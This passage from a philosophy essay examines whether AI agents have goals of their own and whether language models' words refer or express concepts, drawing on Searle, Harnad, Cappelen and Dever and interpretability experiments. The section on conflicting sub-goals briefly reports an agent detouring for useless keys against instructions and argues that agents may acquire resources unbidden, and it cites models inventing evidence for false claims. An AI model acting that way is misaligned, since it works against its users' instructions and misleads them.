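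It is also unclear which aim the training selects. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a model comes to aim at truth because most of the people who wrote its training text were trying to say something true. But in the first stage of training, the model scores well if it predicts the next word of a text, whether the text is true or false. The philosopher Emma Borg objects that the standard for a model's output is plausibility, since models invent evidence to support their false claims. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are often irrational too, yet nobody concludes that people don't aim at truth. That is a fair reply to an objection based on mistakes, but it doesn't explain why training would select truth rather than likely-sounding text, which is the same difficulty that arose with the magnetic bacteria.

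An agent's goal at a given moment is more specific still. Training may have given the agent a general tendency to do what users ask, but it was the user who wanted the March bill. If training is selection, the general goal could be the agent's own, while the particular one is taken from the user. A police dog may be in a similar position, since its handler decides what it searches for each day.

### When sub-goals conflict with instructions

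If an agent works against what its users and designers want, it seems odd to say that it is pursuing their goals. The agent in the grid worked against them in a small way. It was told to reach the goal square, but it sometimes took a detour for a key that opened nothing.

Fourie explains how such conflicts can arise without supposing that the agent has ends of its own. Bricks and beams are necessary only if somebody wants a house, which Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. In the same way, if people give an agent a distant goal where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources first, even though nobody told it to. People may also impose conflicting ends on it in training, in deployment and in a particular request. Fourie concludes that developers should manage such sub-goals as normal features of complicated artefacts, because they can't remove them like bugs.

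Fourie seems right that conflict alone proves little, since the miswired thermostat also worked against everyone's wishes without having a goal of its own. But his account makes it harder to say whose goal it was to collect useless keys, because no user or designer wanted the agent to do that. If every goal has to belong to somebody, this one can only belong to the agent. Otherwise, it may belong to nobody, which is still an exception to the argument that all the agent's goals belong to people.

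Cappelen and Dever also point out that a model can choose some of its goals. If ChatGPT is given a chess position and asked to decide whether to play to win or to lose, it can pick one and play accordingly. One objection is that it chooses only because someone asked it to. They answer that people rarely choose their interests on the basis of some further interest either. That is true, but people and dogs want things before anyone asks them for anything, while an agent normally does nothing without an instruction.

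### Does anything depend on success?

Jonas would have said that all these replies miss the point, because nothing is at stake for the agent. Cappelen and Dever disagree. They think ChatGPT wants to answer questions, that deleting it or training it on false information would thwart that want, and that how well anything's life goes depends partly on whether it achieves its goals. One objection is that nothing changes for a model when it fails. They reply that a person's life can go better or worse even after death, depending on whether that person's projects succeed.

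A dead person's projects matter because they belonged to someone who once had interests, and we are still trying to find out whether the agent has any. Cappelen and Dever infer from the agent's goals that it has something to gain or lose. Jonas reasoned the other way, inferring that an organism has goals from what it can lose. We could check separately that the bacterium had something to lose, since it dies without food. An agent that fails to find the bill has the same weights afterwards as one that succeeds, unless its developers use the attempt for further training.

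### Compared with the dog and the torpedo

The agent can switch between far more means than the torpedo can. It can look in another folder, search by another word or fetch a key, and these actions have little in common except that they serve the task, as Bennett's unity condition requires. At least judging by the grid experiments, the agent is less dependable when it can't see its surroundings all at once, a situation dogs handle well.

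The agent can also pursue something that isn't there. If the user has already deleted the electricity bill for March, the agent will still look for it and will reject the one for April. A torpedo in an empty sea contains nothing that specifies a ship, but the agent's record still contains the words "electricity bill for March", and the agent compares each file with them. This comparison is part of the loop and changes what the agent does next, so the agent registers that it has the wrong file. Whether those words mean a bill to the agent, or only to the user who typed them, depends on whether the model understands them.

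The agent's goals are less clearly its own than the dog's are. They control what it does and can differ from what any of its designers or users want, so they aren't simply those people's goals. But the agent has no needs that we can identify apart from its tasks. In that respect it is closer to the torpedo than to the bacterium, although it is much better than either at finding its target.

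## A language model that uses the word "bone"

Considering a language model trained only on text can help show whether the words in the agent's record could mean anything to the agent itself. Such a model can write that dogs gnaw bones, that bones contain calcium and that a broken bone takes weeks to heal, but it has never smelled, chewed or dug up a bone. The dog has done all three, though it knows few words or none.

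Accounts of concepts disagree about whether the dog or the model better grasps the concept of a bone. Brandom requires inference, which seems to favour the model. Allen's test is whether an animal can tell bones from other things and notice its own mistakes, which favours the dog. Davidson required both language and objects that speakers respond to together, so on his account the dog lacks language and the model lacks the shared objects. Most leading models now learn from images as well as text, but the text-only model shows how much a system can learn from words alone.

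### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rulebook to choose which characters to pass back, going only by the shapes of the characters he receives. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what this man does, and that running a program therefore cannot be enough for understanding.

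Searle accepted that machines can think. He regarded brains as machines of a very special kind, as Bishop and Nasuto (2026) point out in *From Maps to Metabolism*. He denied only that something could understand simply because it ran the right program.

The obvious reply is that the man is one part of the system, and the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the characters meant. But to imitate a present-day model, he would have to memorise billions of numbers and calculate for years to produce one answer. The fact that he could do this without understanding the answer tells us little about whether the calculation as a whole involves understanding, since an English speaker knows English even though no single nerve cell in her brain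 does. The thought experiment doesn't show that the whole system does understand, either, and it leaves open what could connect the characters with bones.

### A dictionary with no way out

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more characters, never to the things they stand for.

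Harnad had in mind older AI systems, whose programmers wrote the symbols and rules by hand. A language model turns each piece of a word into a vector, a long list of numbers. During training, words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "bone" ends up near "skeleton" and "marrow". But the numbers come entirely from text, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same problem arises for these vectors.

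In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the point with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages along an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages usually follow which, and starts answering in place of one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give a useful answer.

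A current model would probably give her sensible advice, because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks, so the octopus is a poor guide to what a model can do. But we can't tell from good advice whether the model's word "bear" is about bears.

### Borrowing a word from its speakers

One answer is that the word is about bears because the people who wrote the text were writing about bears. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two cases. In the first, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, a student who has read one mistaken sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, sends a friend the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

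Luke's one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so his beliefs can't make the name refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that a word can refer through its history. Luke got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that goes back to Peano. Most people who have heard of the stapes, a tiny bone in the ear, have never seen one, but they can refer to it in the same way.

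A model's training text consists of words with such histories, and a word's history can fix what it refers to even if its user has no access to that history. The objection that the model receives only shapes is therefore mistaken. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers, and that its fluent conversation is some evidence that it does. They don't claim to have proved that its words refer.

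A system may need very little to borrow a word's reference. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even a program that picks single words at random from human writing produces words that refer. If it prints "Shakespeare", that word inherits its reference from the original. By this standard, the imagined parrot's "red" refers to red because the trainer's word did. The model's "bone" could therefore have a meaning through borrowed reference even if the model has no concept of a bone. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model refers to anything by using them.

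Kripke added a condition that could exclude the model. Whoever receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on (quoted in Cappelen and Dever's earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible*, 2024). Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her dog has started a new chain. Mandelkern and Linzen answer one version of this objection by arguing that if intending to refer to Peano meant having a correct description of him in mind, Luke would fail the condition too. But Luke presumably does intend to use the name as others use it. Training makes a model follow other people's usage, and whether that amounts to an intention is part of the dispute.

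New names are harder to explain by borrowing. Suppose a user describes a bone her dog has brought home, and the model suggests calling it "Old Knobbly". Nobody in the training text used that name for that bone. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* treats such names as a challenge to the idea that a model only passes on other people's meanings, and suggests that the names would make sense if models had beliefs and intentions of their own. Alternatively, the user could have fixed the reference herself by accepting the name. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, claims only that models may have a derivative kind of reference that reaches the world through language.

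### Training for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and ask whether a model's inner states could be about things regardless of how anyone interprets them. On their view, a state must carry information about a thing and have the function of carrying it. A model easily meets the first condition because it learns from text, and people's dealings with the world have shaped what they write. Most people likewise know about enriched uranium only from what others have told them.

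For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to selection, as Millikan and Dretske did with bacteria. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and adjust the weights to make the preferred answers more probable. For example, a model asked whether sharks have bones might answer once that they do and once that their skeletons are made of cartilage. If the judges reward accuracy, the training strengthens whatever inner states help the model answer correctly about sharks. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of tracking facts about sharks, and that they can fail to do so.

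But judges can reward only what they *believe* to be accurate. If most of them thought that sharks had bones, the same training would strengthen the wrong answer. The function might be to track what judges believe, much as the magnetic bacterium's crystals might indicate only the direction of the field. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it misguided to demand that a theory of representation identify exactly one content in every case. That seems reasonable when the two descriptions always fit the same cases, but if judges were wrong about sharks, their beliefs would explain what the model learned better than the facts would.

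Coelho Mollo and Millière also make a more tentative argument about the first stage of training, which rewards only correct predictions of the next word. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. The sofa test, for example, has 16 pairings of things with hiding places. If people could express each in 1,000 ways, a network could either memorise 16,000 sentences or keep track of which object is where. Keeping track uses the network's weights much more efficiently, so training should favour it. They expect this to happen only in limited areas, because most text follows no such tidy rules.

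Because their account depends on history, it has the same odd consequence as the case of the dog made by lightning. They imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one exactly. The two would give identical answers about bones, but on their view only the trained network's states would be about anything. They accept this. They also say that their account doesn't show that a model understands anything, so *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding adds if it isn't evidence of understanding. One gain is a standard of error that doesn't depend on the reader, which the thermostat lacked.

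### Adding a camera

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to refer to things. In their view, text-only models can achieve reference through the kind of selection just described. CLIP, a system from 2021, learned to match images with their captions, but its training rewarded only correct matching, which they consider insufficient. This judgment seems too strict, because a system that matches "bone" with new pictures of bones, and not with pictures of sticks, does at least what Herrnstein's pigeons did with trees.

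Searle had considered a version of this reply in which the program controls a robot with a camera and limbs. He thought the robot made no difference, because the man in the room would not know that some of the symbols he received came from a camera or that some he sent out moved the robot's arms. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) divides the robot's work into three steps. Sensors turn light or pressure into voltages and then into numbers, a program that handles only numbers does the calculations, and motors turn the results into movement.

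However, a dog's brain also receives only input from a bone, in the form of nerve impulses from the nose, eyes and mouth. If the robot's states weren't about bones because its sensors only give it more input, the dog's states wouldn't be about bones either. Searle and Lerchner therefore need some further difference between brains and programs, and both think there is one. Lerchner grants that sensors and motors solve the problem of connecting symbols with outside things, but he denies that they give the robot any experience.

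### A board inside a network

Researchers can also look inside a model for states that function as concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments with Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists did not include the rules or describe the board, but the network developed a record of which squares were empty, which held the current player's pieces and which held the opponent's. When Nanda and colleagues changed one of the opponent's pieces in this record to the current player's, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. So the network was using the record, whereas it remained doubtful whether the agent in the grid used its map.

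In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, reported a similar experiment on one of its general models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it supplied "Austin". Among the steps leading to that answer, they found a pattern of activity that corresponded to Texas, which the sentence had not mentioned. When they replaced this pattern with the one for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". They say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the result is evidence that the model sometimes uses intermediate steps like this, but it doesn't show that they are typical.

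The Texas pattern has something like the role that Brandom requires, which the imagined parrot lacks. Dallas activates the pattern, the pattern leads to Austin, and replacing it with the pattern for another state leads to a different capital.

But the role doesn't determine what the pattern refers to. Suppose two people play Othello and a third copies down the moves from the wrong side of the board, so that she reads each square as the one diagonally opposite. Her list describes an equally legal game, because turning the board halfway round changes neither the rules nor the starting position. The lists of moves used to train Othello-GPT therefore can't determine which corner of a real board is "a1". Players connect the label with one corner by the way they use it. We can learn a lot about inference from a network's inner workings, but what its patterns refer to may still depend on history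 or on contact with the world.

### How steady are the inferences?

The inferences can be patchy. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, and then to name the celebrity when given the parent. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but usually failed to name her son. Across all the pairs, it named the parent correctly 79% of the time and the celebrity 33% of the time. Reversing such a fact should be as easy as inferring "east" from "west", and GPT-4 could do it when the fact was stated in the prompt, but it had trouble reversing facts it had learned in training.

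In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but were much worse at using them to classify, write or edit examples. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed an ABAB verse with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

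Newer models may well do better on both tests. The results still matter for the theory, because a person who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one and usually produce one. Examiners rely on this when they take a good definition as evidence that a student has grasped the concept. The same definition from a model is weaker evidence. However, GPT-4o did recognise its own failure when asked, which is roughly what Allen's second condition requires.

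Cappelen and Dever would reply, as they did about truth, that people make mistakes too. Children often make things up, and nobody doubts that they have minds. Mistakes alone don't rule out a mind, and Brandom, too, asks for mastery of only some of a concept's inferences. But the kind of mistake in the rhyme case suggests that defining a word and using it may be more separate in these models than in people, so a model could have part of what we call a concept without the rest.

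### The case for crediting the model

Cappelen and Dever begin with a user who asks ChatGPT for the capital of France and gets an answer. They argue that answering a question involves understanding it, and that understanding comes with knowledge, beliefs and other mental capacities because these all depend on one another. They therefore credit the model with all of them. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

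Cappelen and Dever argue that even if a model predicts words, it doesn't follow that it is *just* predicting words. A hundred-dollar bill is woven linen and cotton, but it also has value. A sceptic could respond that predicting words explains everything the model does. But "everything" either includes understanding, which concedes that the model understands, or excludes it, which assumes without argument that the model doesn't.

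They treat arguments from grounding, embodiment and the like as having one form: understanding requires some feature, the model lacks it, so the model doesn't understand. They answer either that the model has the feature or that understanding doesn't require it. They can also argue in the other direction. If understanding requires grounding, and the model plainly understands, then it must be grounded in some way, even if nobody has yet worked out how. People reason like this about each other all the time, as when they know that a butcher's word "bone" is about bones without having a theory of reference.

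The argument then depends on the word "plainly". People who watched Heider and Simmel's film of moving shapes also found it plain that the shapes were chasing one another. A conversation is far better evidence than a short film, since the model can handle questions that nobody prepared it for. But Searle designed the Chinese room as a case in which the answers are perfect and understanding is still in doubt, so a defender can't simply start by assuming that the model understood. The defender's case is strongest against sceptics who set a standard that people would fail too.

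### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but presents the argument as his own. He mainly argues that running a program could never produce consciousness. A chip goes through a series of voltages, but nothing in the voltages determines which ranges count as the same symbol or what the symbols stand for. Someone has to decide that. The same series could represent a melody, the melody played backwards or a stream of share prices. He concludes that computation exists only relative to a "mapmaker", a living, experiencing agent who assigns the symbols, and therefore can't create such an agent.

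A bare series of voltages has many readings, but if the chip controls an arm that picks bones out of a pile of sticks, reading the voltages as share prices won't help anyone predict what the arm picks up. Dennett made the same point about a thermostat with richer connections to its room. Lerchner adds that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because of what the voltage means. But a nerve cell also fires when a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner answers that an organism doesn't need an outside interpreter, because its metabolism already divides up its surroundings in ways that matter to it. His argument then depends more on metabolism than on the claim about computation.

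He makes a separate claim about concepts that doesn't depend on any view about conscious machines. To form the concept "red", he says, an agent must have experiences of red and extract what they share. A program can group similar data, but without experiences to unify the group, it has only a cluster of numbers. On this view, the dog could have a concept of a bone if it has experiences, but the model could not.

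People have concepts of many things they have never experienced, such as the stapes, a tiny bone in the ear. Lerchner can explain this because he thinks the mind builds new ideas from old ones. Someone who knows red things and whales, for example, can imagine a flying red whale. A person who has never seen a stapes has still felt small, hard things, while the text-only model has felt nothing. This difference is real, but Lerchner doesn't explain why a concept has to be based on experience and not just on reliable contact. Like Brandom's demand for inference, his requirement is partly a decision about which states to call concepts.

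### Hunger and meaning

Bishop and Nasuto agree with Lerchner about computation and trace his argument back through Searle and others. They add more of the biology by drawing on their own earlier work, which grounds meaning in bodily states such as hunger and pain. A robot's designer can give it a number that falls when its battery runs low, but that value comes from outside the robot, whereas an animal's hunger is its own, for much the same reason that Jonas gave. They call a robot without such needs a "tin-can" robot, however good its sensors are.

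Bishop and Nasuto don't think living tissue is enough either. Researchers including Nasuto connected a culture of rat nerve cells to a mobile robot, and the cells received signals from its sensors and sent back commands. Bishop and Nasuto report that the system showed no evidence of understanding or agency, which they attribute to the missing body. The experiment only weakly supports that explanation, because the culture was also tiny compared with a rat's brain and lacked its structure.

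Unlike the others, Bishop and Nasuto's account explains why a bone matters to a hungry dog but not to a language model, which has no use for one. But an animal's needs explain why things matter to it better than they explain what its states are about. Adler's bacteria needed food and still swam toward a sugar they couldn't use. People also think about prime numbers and the far side of the Moon, which meet no bodily need. Bishop and Nasuto could reply that only a creature with needs can mean anything, and that it can then mean things it doesn't need. That may be true, but an animal's hunger doesn't by itself show that meaning depends on having needs.

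### Can the model recombine what it sorts?

The model can combine words. If a current model is told that the bone is in a boot, the boot is in a car and the car has gone to Leeds, it will answer that the bone is in Leeds. It can write that Fido is chasing a cat or that a cat is chasing Fido, a reversal that Camp doubted a dog could manage in thought. Judged by its sentences, the model meets Evans's generality constraint better than any dog. But Evans proposed the constraint as a requirement on thoughts, and he did not claim that anything that recombines words is thinking. A program that shuffled nouns and verbs at random would produce the same pairings. The answer about Leeds is better evidence of thinking, because the model drew a consequence from the new combination.

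For Brandom, that counts in the model's favour, though a text-only model can't report that something in front of it is a bone, and its inferences may be too uneven for it to have some concepts. McDowell would ask whether it can reconsider its reasons. A model can criticise its own answer in writing and then change it, as the shop assistant did with the tie, but it is unclear whether the model is reconsidering or only producing the kind of text people write when they do. Newen and Bartels's standard, which requires classing one thing in several ways, suits the model well if it can work from descriptions of things. Allen's standard doesn't suit a text-only model, which never picks up a plaster bone and finds out that it was wrong, but a model with a camera and an arm could be tested this way.

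Glock held that we can ascribe to a creature only thoughts that its behaviour can express. The model can express an expectation about next Tuesday, which no dog can, but only in words, and the question is whether those words mean anything to the model. Davidson would find in the model the language he found lacking in the dog, but a text-only model shares no objects with the people it talks to, so it can't compare its responses to an object with theirs.

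Cappelen and Dever would say without reservation that the model combines concepts in new thoughts. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say at most that some of the states it combines are about the world. Lerchner accepts that AI reproduces the rules of recombination flawlessly, but denies that it has any concepts to recombine. Bishop and Nasuto would also deny that the model has concepts, since on their account nothing it writes about bones has any significance for it.
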